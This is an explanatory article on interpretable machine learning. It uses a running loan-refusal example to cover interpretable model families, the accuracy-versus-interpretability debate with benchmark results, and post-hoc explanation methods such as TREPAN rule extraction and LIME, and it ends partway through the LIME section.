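# Interpretable machine learning: its history, its main methods, its open problems and why explanation methods disagree

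## What it means to interpret a model, and how the field grew

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how people can understand what a learned model does. Machine learning fits a model to data instead of having a programmer write its rules. The result may be a short equation that a person can check or a network of billions of numbers, too large to understand by reading. Researchers in the field build models simple enough to follow and develop methods that partly explain more complex ones. Some of them call the field explainable AI.

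### A loan application

Suppose a bank wants to know which applicants will fail to repay. It has records of past borrowers and the outcome of each loan. A training algorithm searches for a function that turns each borrower's record into a probability of default, with the probabilities matching the actual outcomes as closely as possible. The resulting function, with its numbers fixed, is the trained model. Its inputs are called features, such as the number of late payments, the age of the credit file and the share of the card limit in use. Its output for one applicant is a prediction, such as a 20 per cent chance of default. The bank then applies its own rule to turn the prediction into a decision, for instance by refusing everyone above 15 per cent.

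*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates one such refusal. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. The model, a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, adds up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no questions, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. The effect of heavy card use can therefore vary with the payment history and the age of the credit file, so a fixed table of points cannot show how much it counted against this applicant.

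The bank's engineers want an explanation to help them find faults in the model. A model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons, which researchers call the Clever Hans phenomenon, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) says that such models perform excellently in training and poorly in practice. A loan model might rely on a branch code because one branch screened its customers well, then go wrong when that branch changes its staff.

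An economist could study the same model to learn something about default. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave data analysis two goals, predicting future outcomes and learning how nature connects inputs to outcomes. In the late 1970s, Breiman grew a decision tree from Colorado court records to find out why criminal trials took so long. One split isolated a single district with longer delays, and Breiman overheard one judge tell another that this was no surprise. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, hope to learn in a similar way from models trained on chess or Go, which may contain solutions their developers never anticipated. But Breiman warned that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and they may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it badly.

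In the United States, Regulation B, a federal rule on credit applications, also requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons or notice of the right to receive them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, even if their link to creditworthiness is obscure, as with "age of automobile". The notice need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. The required explanation is therefore a very short list drawn from a calculation that may involve dozens of features. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that both the text and the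 purpose of the law require explanations to be faithful, meaning that they accurately reflect how the model behaved.

The applicant may want to contest the decision, as a customer in Austria did after a mobile operator refused them a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), summarises the ruling. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but the company might meet the standard by telling the customer how far the result would have changed with different data.

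### The basic distinctions

A model is interpretable if a person can see how it predicts by reading its own structure, such as the weights of a regression, a list of rules or the branches of a small decision tree. Rudin and colleagues describe training such a model by minimising prediction error as usual, but under a constraint or penalty that favours models people can follow. The right constraint depends on the domain. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an already trained model, produced by a separate method that leaves the model unchanged. People usually use one for a black box, a model that is too complex to read or whose owner withholds its internals.

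A bank that has to explain its refusals can train an interpretable model, or it can train a more complex one and explain its predictions afterwards. As an example of the first approach, the textbook chapter *Methods Overview* describes training a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, instead of a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The two approaches are not sharply separated. A regression with hundreds of features and complicated interaction terms is hard to interpret, as Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and so is a deep tree. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of interpretability that would clearly separate them.

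The choice matters because a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. A regression's weights are the calculation itself, but a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method and may not match the model's calculation. Rudin and colleagues use the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation to COMPAS in which race was an important variable, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues consider this inference mistaken, because a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original model. They add that it remains unclear how COMPAS depends on race, which is unsurprising because outsiders cannot inspect its formula.

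A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global explanation concerns a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The refused applicant needs a local explanation, and a regulator checking all of the bank's lending needs a global one. The two can differ sharply: if very few applicants have ever been bankrupt, bankruptcy may contribute almost nothing to the model's overall accuracy but still decide the outcome for an applicant who has. Many local explanations are feature attributions, which are lists of scores for how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

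Methods also differ in how much access to the model they require. A model-specific method relies on the structure of one type of model. For example, a researcher might examine what the units inside a neural network respond to. A model-agnostic method requires only that a researcher can feed in inputs and collect predictions, so it works on any model, including one behind a vendor's interface. This is also useful to engineers, who commonly train many kinds of model on the same data and keep whichever predicts best, because they can use the same method on any type they choose.

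Molnar and colleagues sort the methods into three groups by what the investigator does with the model. In the first, the investigator analyses the model's components, for example by reading the weights of a loan regression, following an applicant down a tree or, with more effort, generating images that strongly activate part of an image-recognition network. In the second, the investigator changes the inputs and watches the output, for example by lowering the applicant's card use from 53 to 30 per cent, keeping everything else the same, and recording how far the predicted risk falls. In the third, the investigator fits a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the black box, either for all applicants or only for those similar to this one. Surrogates combine the other two approaches, since the investigator first queries the black box and then analyses the components of the copy.

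Most methods that study changes in the input are model-agnostic, but saliency maps are an exception. Computing these heatmaps over an image's pixels requires access to the network's gradients, the rates at which its output changes as each pixel changes.

### From regression to language models

Molnar and colleagues recount that Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet were using linear regression at the beginning of the nineteenth century, and that regression models stayed readable because statisticians restricted their form before fitting them. Research on learning decision rules and trees began in the middle of the twentieth century. Early AI systems that used logical inference could print a trace of their steps as an explanation, but Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, judge that these explanations did not meet users' needs.

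In the mid-1980s neural networks and decision trees attracted a new community, mostly young computer scientists, physicists and engineers, who judged models by their predictive accuracy. Breiman, a member of this community, gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and random forests an F. But on a letter-recognition dataset, a single tree misclassified 12.4 per cent of the test cases and a random forest only 3.4 per cent. Rudin and colleagues deny that accuracy and interpretability conflict in general. Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests made them somewhat easier to interpret by introducing a built-in measure of each feature's importance, which became one of the field's milestones.

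A deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and within two years researchers were visualising what its layers had learned. Papers and web searches on interpretability rose sharply around 2015. The US government added to the demand through DARPA, its military research agency, which drew up an explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

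The European Parliament adopted the GDPR in April 2016. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016), Goodman and Flaxman expected the law to create, in effect, a right to explanation. They thought an adequate explanation should at least show which features count most and whether belonging to a minority changes an applicant's chances of a loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) objected that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation. The Austrian ruling of 2025 favoured the customer on whether the GDPR contains such a right.

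Much of the newer research looks inside language models. In a survey, Barez and colleagues trace this research from studies of transformers, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, to work on circuits, which are connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders, an unsupervised technique, to extract millions of recurring internal patterns from large models. The survey covers older attribution methods only briefly because they identify which inputs matter but not the computation that links inputs to outputs. A lender that must give an applicant a list of reasons still needs to know which inputs mattered.

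### One refusal, two main reasons

Models that are about equally accurate can rely on different variables. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories of one incident. He illustrated it with three regressions that relied on different variables but had errors within 1 per cent of each other. As a result, two banks with different models may well give the same person different reasons for their decisions. The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a class whose accuracy is within a small tolerance of the best.

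Reasons can also conflict when there is only one model. The CFPB commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons behind a credit score. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or for those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose the score is a sum of points, and two of the factors look like this (the numbers are invented):

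| | Payment history | Credit in use |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 points | 25 points |
| Average of applicants near the pass mark | 60 points | 45 points |
| Average of all applicants | 65 points | 70 points |

The applicant falls short of applicants near the pass mark by 30 points on payment history and 20 on credit in use, so payment history is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 35 and 45 points, so credit in use is the main reason. The letter would probably list both factors anyway, since there are only two. But if there were twenty factors and the letter had room for four, the choice of comparison could determine whether a factor is listed.

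Sudjianto and Burakov found something similar for their simulated applicant, using a far more complicated model. They first compared the applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, and the delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. They then compared the applicant with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more similar. These people used 27 per cent of their revolving credit on average, against the applicant's 53 per cent, and revolving credit now contributed most. The attribution method, the model and the credit record were the same in both comparisons.

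Switching methods introduces further choices of this kind, such as how to treat correlated features. Two respected methods, both applied correctly to the same model prediction, can therefore give different main reasons for it. There is no agreed way to judge between them, since Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

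## Models that can be read directly: equations, rules, trees and additive models

A bank that wants a loan model it can read directly can choose from a few families. A regression adds up weighted features, a decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, a scoring system adds up whole-number points, and an additive model adds up curves, typically one per feature. Any of these models becomes unreadable if it grows large enough, and even a small one can be misread in ways specific to its family.

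### Regression equations

Linear regression predicts a number with the equation b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ, where the x's are features and the w's are weights. The training algorithm usually picks the weights that minimise the squared differences between predictions and actual outcomes. The weight w₁ is the change in the prediction when x₁ rises by one unit and every other feature stays the same.

Logistic regression uses the same sum to predict the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the odds (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment). A weight of 0.7 on late payments means that each additional late payment roughly doubles the odds. This raises a 5 per cent risk of default to nearly 10 per cent, and a 50 per cent risk to 67 per cent.

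Weights are harder to interpret when features move together, because each weight describes the effect of changing one feature while "every other feature stays the same". Few people increase their card balance without also increasing the share of their limit in use, so the data contain little evidence about the effect of either one alone. The algorithm can divide the effect between them in many ways that fit about equally well, and one weight may even be negative.

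Linear models are also limited to straight-line relationships. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives the example of using age to predict reoffending. The risk should fall with age and then level off, but a linear model has to change the predicted risk by the same amount for each year of age.

For a regression with too many terms to read, Robert Tibshirani's lasso (1996) adds a penalty to the quantity that the algorithm minimises:

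(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The first part is the usual squared error over n borrowers. The second is the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by a number λ that the analyst sets, often by trying several values on data held back from training. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and measured on a common scale, and ordinary regression would give three of them weights of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. With λ at 0.10, the lasso moves each weight 0.10 towards zero, stopping at zero. This leaves weights of 0.40, 0.10 and 0, so the third feature drops out of the equation. A penalty on squared weights would shrink all three but would not remove any.

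The lasso can give a relevant feature a weight of zero. If two features carry nearly the same information, it tends to keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample of borrowers could reverse the choice.

### Rules written by experts

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, helped doctors identify bacterial infections and choose antibiotics. Its several hundred rules came from medical experts rather than from training on data. Under one rule, if a patient had bacteria in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, then there was suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that the organism was Bacteroides.

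To identify an organism, MYCIN worked backwards from rules that could name one, trying to establish their conditions and asking the doctor for any fact it could not infer. If the doctor answered a question by typing WHY, MYCIN displayed, in English, the rule it was trying to apply and the conditions it had already established. Typing WHY again displayed the rule one level higher, which depended on the first rule's conclusion. The command HOW listed the rules behind a conclusion already reached. These explanations were faithful because they showed the rules the program was running.

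A readable rule can still omit the reason behind it. William Clancey, who built a teaching program on top of MYCIN, discussed its rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). The drug can permanently stain developing teeth, but the rule did not include this reason. A doctor could see which rule had excluded the drug but could not judge from the rule alone whether a severe infection justified an exception. Models learned from data have the same limitation, because a weight or a branch records a pattern without the reason for it.

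### Trees and rule lists

A decision tree learns its questions from data. Breiman and three colleagues published the best-known algorithm, CART, in 1984. It starts with all borrowers in one group, tries every feature and cut-off, and keeps the question that best separates defaulters from the rest. It repeats this within each new group, and later prunes branches that add little. To read a prediction, a person follows one borrower's answers to a final group, called a leaf, and looks up the default rate there. Ten levels of questions can produce 1,024 leaves, so a reader can follow one borrower through a deep tree but cannot take in the whole model.

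CART chooses each question without considering later ones, so it can miss good trees. Suppose borrowers default mainly when exactly one of two conditions holds. Neither condition predicts default by itself, so asking about either one alone doesn't improve CART's predictions, although two levels of questions would capture the pattern. Rudin points out that CART never optimises the tree as a whole, and that newer algorithms can find accurate trees with few leaves in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. They can also list every good small tree for a dataset, which was hardly possible on a computer in 1984. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) instead adjusts all the questions in a tree together, as in training a neural network. Its trees outperformed those from other methods on most of the benchmark datasets and were about the same size after pruning.

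A rule list is a tree with a single long branch. Here is an invented one for the loan applicant of the previous section, who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 per cent of the available revolving credit:

1. If the applicant had a serious delinquency in the past year and uses more than half of their revolving credit, the risk of default is 24 per cent.
2. Otherwise, if the credit file is less than two years old, the risk is 14 per cent.
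3. Otherwise, the risk is 4 per cent.

The applicant meets both conditions in the first line, so the predicted risk is 24 per cent and a bank with a 15 per cent limit refuses the loan. The two conditions are the complete explanation. But if the applicant used 49 per cent of the credit and had an older file, the third line would apply and the predicted risk would be 4 per cent. Four points of credit use is not a plausible reason for someone to be six times safer. The prediction jumps because a list this short has only three possible predictions.

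The later lines are also easy to misread. The 4 per cent in line 3 is the default rate among everyone left over from the first two lines, including people with a delinquency and moderate credit use, so it does not mean that an old credit file makes a borrower safe. The twentieth line of a longer list would apply only to people who matched none of the first nineteen lines, and few readers could keep that group in mind.

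Short lists of rules can be surprisingly accurate. The COMPAS score, which predicts reoffending, may need more than 130 variables, and typing errors in them have affected its results. Rudin and colleagues report that COMPAS seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses little more than age and criminal history.

### Points and curves

Doctors often use scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points. CHADS₂, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation). It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, being 75 or older and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke. Rudin and colleagues note that people can memorise systems of this size. An analyst can make a scoring system by rounding the weights of a regression, but this can reduce accuracy, so newer methods search directly for the best whole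 numbers. As with the rule list, the cut-offs are abrupt, so a patient gains a full point on their 75th birthday.

A generalized additive model replaces the points with curves:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability of default, and g converts it to a scale suitable for adding, here the log-odds. Each f is a curve that the algorithm learns for one feature. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, describe the standard way to build each curve, as a weighted sum of simple fixed shapes with a penalty on roughness that keeps it from fitting noise in the data. A reader can plot the curves one by one. Analysts usually shift each curve so that it averages zero over the data, so a value above zero means a higher risk than usual.

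With invented curve values, the refused applicant's prediction looks like this:

| | As applied | With credit use at 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Constant b | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Recent delinquency | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Credit in use | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Age of credit file | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total log-odds | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Risk of default | 23% | 14% |

Paying down the cards would lower the log-odds by 0.6 and bring the applicant just under the 15 per cent limit. The reduction in log-odds is the same for everyone who goes from 53 to 30 per cent, whatever their history, but the change in risk differs. An applicant with a clean payment record, which contributes −0.1 to the log-odds instead of +0.9, would go from 10 per cent to 6. The effects add up in log-odds but not in percentages, which is easy to forget when reading the curves.

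A model with a separate curve for each feature cannot show that heavy credit use is more dangerous for people who have missed payments. Later additive models therefore include functions of two features, which a reader can view as a coloured map. The most widely used is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). For each feature in turn, its algorithm fits a very small tree to the remaining errors using only that feature, then adds a fraction of the tree's output to the model. It repeats this for thousands of rounds. Because each tree uses a single feature, the trees for credit use add up to one curve. The algorithm then selects the pairs of features that most improve the fit and learns a function for each pair in a similar way.

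The plots can still be hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and maps of EBMs and similar models are often too jagged for a practitioner to compare with what is known about the subject. Koike restricts the joint effect of each pair of features to a simple, lopsided bell shape. On six benchmarks, this was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with them.

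The number of maps is another problem, since 20 features form 190 pairs. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, also found that maps from their own additive model showed steep slopes in areas with no data. A reader who did not check where the data lay could mistake such a slope for a finding.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network predicted best. Its AUC, the probability that it assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule-learning program trained on the same records had learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

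The pattern was real, because patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients without asthma. The rule correctly predicted who would die under the hospitals' existing practice, but it was dangerous as a guide to whom to send home, because the patients' low risk depended on the intensive care. The researchers chose the less accurate logistic regression over the network because they had found the asthma problem only by reading the rules, and they could not tell what else of this kind the network had learned.

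Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, returned to the problem with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), fitting an additive model with pairwise interactions to the records of 14,199 patients. The model was about as accurate as the black boxes they tried, and anyone could see from its plots that asthma lowered the predicted risk. A history of chest pain also lowered it, probably because those patients also received care quickly.

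The researchers could correct such a model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand. Removing asthma from the records and retraining would have been less reliable, because other features correlated with asthma could have taken over part of its effect. The plots could not show what caused this effect, so explaining it took people who knew how hospitals treated asthma patients.

### Does a readable model predict less well?

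In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the resulting model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) took a similar position in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They accepted that interpretable models are sometimes just as accurate, but called using only such models "often a severe limitation", and argued for explaining black boxes without relying on their internal workings.

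Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes in decisions such as bail and medical treatment. Rudin reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the same model, so nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some people, and the people affected cannot tell whether it is wrong for them. Rudin suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well, a proposal whose practical effect depends on how often such a model exists.

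Rudin and colleagues deny that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they grant that extremely small models almost always lose some accuracy. They add that readable models help people find errors in the data, a practical advantage that benchmarks leave out. Rudin saw this while working on New York's electricity network from 2007. Her team used notes typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the 1880s to predict fires and explosions in manholes. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which the power engineers could read. The engineers' comments helped the team correct the dataset and improve the predictions.

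Rudin's 2025 essay also gives a theoretical reason to expect good simple models, based on Breiman's Rashomon effect. Two borrowers with identical records may have different luck, and because of such noise no model can predict perfectly. Complex models fitted to noisy data tend to learn accidents of the sample and do worse on new cases, which leads analysts to use simpler models. A larger share of these look about equally good, so the Rashomon set is large. If it contains a complicated curve and everything close to it, it probably also contains a smoother curve that is nearly as accurate. The argument assumes that simple models can closely approximate complex ones, and it makes a good simple model likely but not certain.

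Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, described such a case to Breiman in a reply to the 2001 paper. Every model Hoadley fitted with 27 to 36 borrower characteristics performed the same on test data, and his additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connections. Breiman called the company's algorithm an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm and thinks Breiman missed this because he counted only linear models and CART trees as simple.

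Rudin does not extend the argument to images and language, where complex neural networks have a large advantage. Outcomes in these tasks are not noisy, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. The same was true of the letter-recognition task on which Breiman's random forest easily beat a single tree. The disagreement is therefore mainly about tables of meaningful features, such as loan records.

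Evidence from before the newest models mostly supports Rudin's view. Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that compared additive models with neural networks on 430 datasets, and found no consistent winner. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, but their advantage had narrowed over time. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven additive models with five black boxes on 20 datasets, and found no strict trade-off on tabular data.

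Since then, tabular foundation models have become much stronger. These are neural networks trained in advance on a great many tables. Given a new table, they take in its labelled rows and predict the missing outcomes directly, with no further training. The main public comparison is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continuously updated leaderboard that uses 51 datasets, which its founders selected by hand from 1,053. It ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win on about 91 per cent of datasets. The leaderboard also reports how much lower the best method's error is than a given model's, as a percentage averaged over the datasets. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of the competing models, reproduces the standings of October 2026:

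| Model | Type | Elo | Average gap to the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | foundation model | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| LightGBM, tuned | boosted trees | 1,410 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned | additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default | many trees | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear, tuned | regression | 988 | 33.8% |

The tuned entries average several versions of the same model, so the EBM in this table is harder to read than a single EBM. It is expected to lose to LightGBM on about 71 per cent of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98 per cent. These results contradict the 2021 view of Rudin and colleagues that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data and that neural networks generally have no advantage there. But the EBM easily beats the default random forest, the type of black box that Breiman recommended. The leaderboard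 does not include single small trees or scoring systems, so it does not test some of the models that Rudin relies on most.

Elo also counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so it doesn't measure whether a model is nearly as good as the best, which is what matters for Rudin's argument. For a yes-or-no outcome, the leaderboard measures error as 1 minus the AUC. If the best model had an AUC of 0.90, a gap of 20.6 per cent would put the EBM at about 0.87. Whether that is nearly as good depends on the decision the model is used for.

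In lending, the newest models seem to gain less. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares the foundation model TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, a popular type of boosted trees, on 14 datasets of loan defaults. TabPFN-3 won on 13 of them, but by only 0.015 in AUC on average. Both are black boxes, so the result does not show how much predictive performance a bank would lose by using an additive model. The gain, though small, counts against Rudin's claim that complex neural networks cannot improve results on noisy problems.

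TabArena also splits each dataset randomly, so its test cases resemble its training cases. A bank's future applicants may not resemble its past ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested how models handle unfamiliar cases by cutting a connected region out of the training data in each of 22 datasets, choosing regions that simple models predicted poorly from the rest of the data. Inside the missing region, their additive model's accuracy fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 datasets, perhaps because its smooth curves extend across a gap better than a tree's steps. On ordinary splits of 300 datasets, the same additive model ranked 11th of 29 for predicting numbers and 7th of 32 for predicting categories. However, it uses every pair of features, so a person would have to read a great many maps.

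Some researchers are trying to make part of a foundation model readable instead. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the network's last layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. A loan officer could see which past borrowers had the most weight in an applicant's score. On 55 datasets, the modified model was no less accurate than existing foundation models. But the weights still come from a neural network that nobody can read, so the officer would not learn why those borrowers were treated as similar to the applicant.

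## Studying a trained model from outside: surrogates, permutation and effect plots

A bank that chooses boosted trees or a neural network can no longer understand its model by reading it, but its analysts can feed in any applicant, real or invented, and record the predicted risk. Several of the field's most common methods need only this kind of access to the model. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original. Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature, and an effect plot shows how predictions change as a feature's value increases.

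### Turning a neural network into rules

Researchers built the first surrogates to combine the accuracy of neural networks with the readable rules of programs like MYCIN. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method for extracting rules from a trained network to 1988 and describe a burst of papers in the 1990s. By 1995 there were enough methods for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to classify them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*.

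Their best-known distinction concerns how far a method looks inside the network. For each unit, a decompositional method finds the combinations of inputs that switch it on and writes each combination as a rule. It then joins the rules into a chain from the loan features to the decision. This assumes that every unit is either on or off, but in most networks a unit can also take values in between. A pedagogical method learns its rules only from the network's outputs, so it works from outside. Eclectic methods combine the two.

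The same classification distinguishes the accuracy of the extracted rules, which is how often they match the true outcomes, from their fidelity, which is how often they match the network's predictions. A set of rules could predict defaults well and still explain the network poorly if its predictions differ from the network's.

The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996 in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a decision tree much as CART does, but the tree learns to predict the network's answers instead of the actual outcomes. Each question in a tree divides the borrowers into smaller groups, so an ordinary algorithm has to choose the lower questions using only a handful of cases. TREPAN can generate more. If a branch contains borrowers with a delinquency who use over half of their credit, it creates random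 borrowers who meet both conditions and has the network classify them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

TREPAN also chooses which branch to extend next by estimating where the tree most often disagrees with the network. It multiplies the share of cases that reach a branch by the rate of disagreement on those cases. A branch that receives 20 per cent of borrowers and disagrees with the network on 10 per cent of them scores 0.02, so TREPAN extends it before a branch that receives 5 per cent and disagrees on 30 per cent, which scores 0.015. The tree stops growing at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

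Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, comparing it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that grew its trees directly from the data:

| Task | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
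| Party of members of Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's copies predicted better than the C4.5 trees on every task, and they were smaller. On protein-coding DNA, the TREPAN tree had 10 questions on average and the C4.5 tree had 155. However, a TREPAN question can be more complicated, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold.

The copies are less convincing as explanations. On the promoter task, the tree and the network disagreed on one case in seven. A bank that used a surrogate like this to explain its model's decisions would give one applicant in seven the reasons for a decision the model had not made. Even where the surrogate and the model agree on a decision, they may have used different features. Rudin and colleagues raised this objection to ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS.

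Research on rule extraction declined after the 1990s, possibly because interest in neural networks fell, and revived with deep learning. Most of the methods in the 89 papers that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed suit small networks with few layers. TREPAN's approach has remained more useful because, as Craven and Shavlik pointed out, it would work on any opaque model. Such a copy is now usually called a global surrogate. An analyst trains a small tree on the black box's predictions and should report its fidelity along with the tree.

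### LIME: a simple copy for one prediction

A small tree may be unable to imitate a complicated model for every applicant at once. But a short piece of a curve is nearly straight, so a simple model might imitate the black box well enough for applicants similar to one person. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, relies on this idea. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define its explanation of an input x as

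ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box and G is a family of simple models, such as linear ones. The expression picks the model g with the lowest total of two quantities. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, with πₓ defining what counts as near, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear explanations, the first quantity is a weighted squared error:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

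Each z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ is a simplified description of that copy, such as a list of the words that remain in a text. D is the distance between the copy and the original. The kernel width σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. Ω is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, which rules out any explanation with more than K features.

In practice, LIME takes four steps:

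1. It makes many altered copies of the input, typically thousands. It removes random words from a text or greys out random patches of an image. For a loan application, it can change the numbers.
2. It obtains the black box's prediction for every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original.
4. It selects up to K features with the lasso, then fits a linear model of these features to the predictions by weighted least squares.

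The weights of the linear model are the explanation. To see how they arise, take an applicant who uses 53 per cent of the available credit and has a six-year-old credit file. Let one unit of distance be 5 percentage points of credit use or one year of file age. LIME would draw its copies at random and change several features at once, but eight copies that each change one feature keep the arithmetic short. With invented predictions, they look like this:

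| Distance from the applicant | Risk with credit use changed | Risk with file age changed | Weight if σ = 1 | Weight if σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (33% in use, or 2 years) | 10% | 28% | 0.0000001 | 0.37 |
| −1 (48% in use, or 5 years) | 23% | 26% | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| 0 (the applicant) | 24% | 24% | 1 | 1 |
| +1 (58% in use, or 7 years) | 25% | 22% | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| +4 (73% in use, or 10 years) | 30% | 20% | 0.0000001 | 0.37 |

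With σ = 1, only the closest copies matter. Between −1 and +1, the risk rises by 2 points with credit use and falls by 4 points with file age, so the linear model has weights of 1.0 and −2.0 per unit. With σ = 4, the distant copies count too. Between −4 and +4, the risk rises by 20 points with credit use and falls by 8 points with file age, and the fitted weights become 2.3 and −1.1. A one-feature explanation would use file age with the narrow kernel and credit use with the wide one.

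Both answers describe the model correctly, because it barely responds to small changes in credit use around 53 per cent but responds strongly to a large cut. An applicant who wants to know how to get the loan probably cares more about the large cut, but LIME's objective doesn't select a width for that purpose. The choice of units also affects the result. If one unit were 20 percentage points of credit use, the copies with changed credit use would all be closer to the applicant and count for more.

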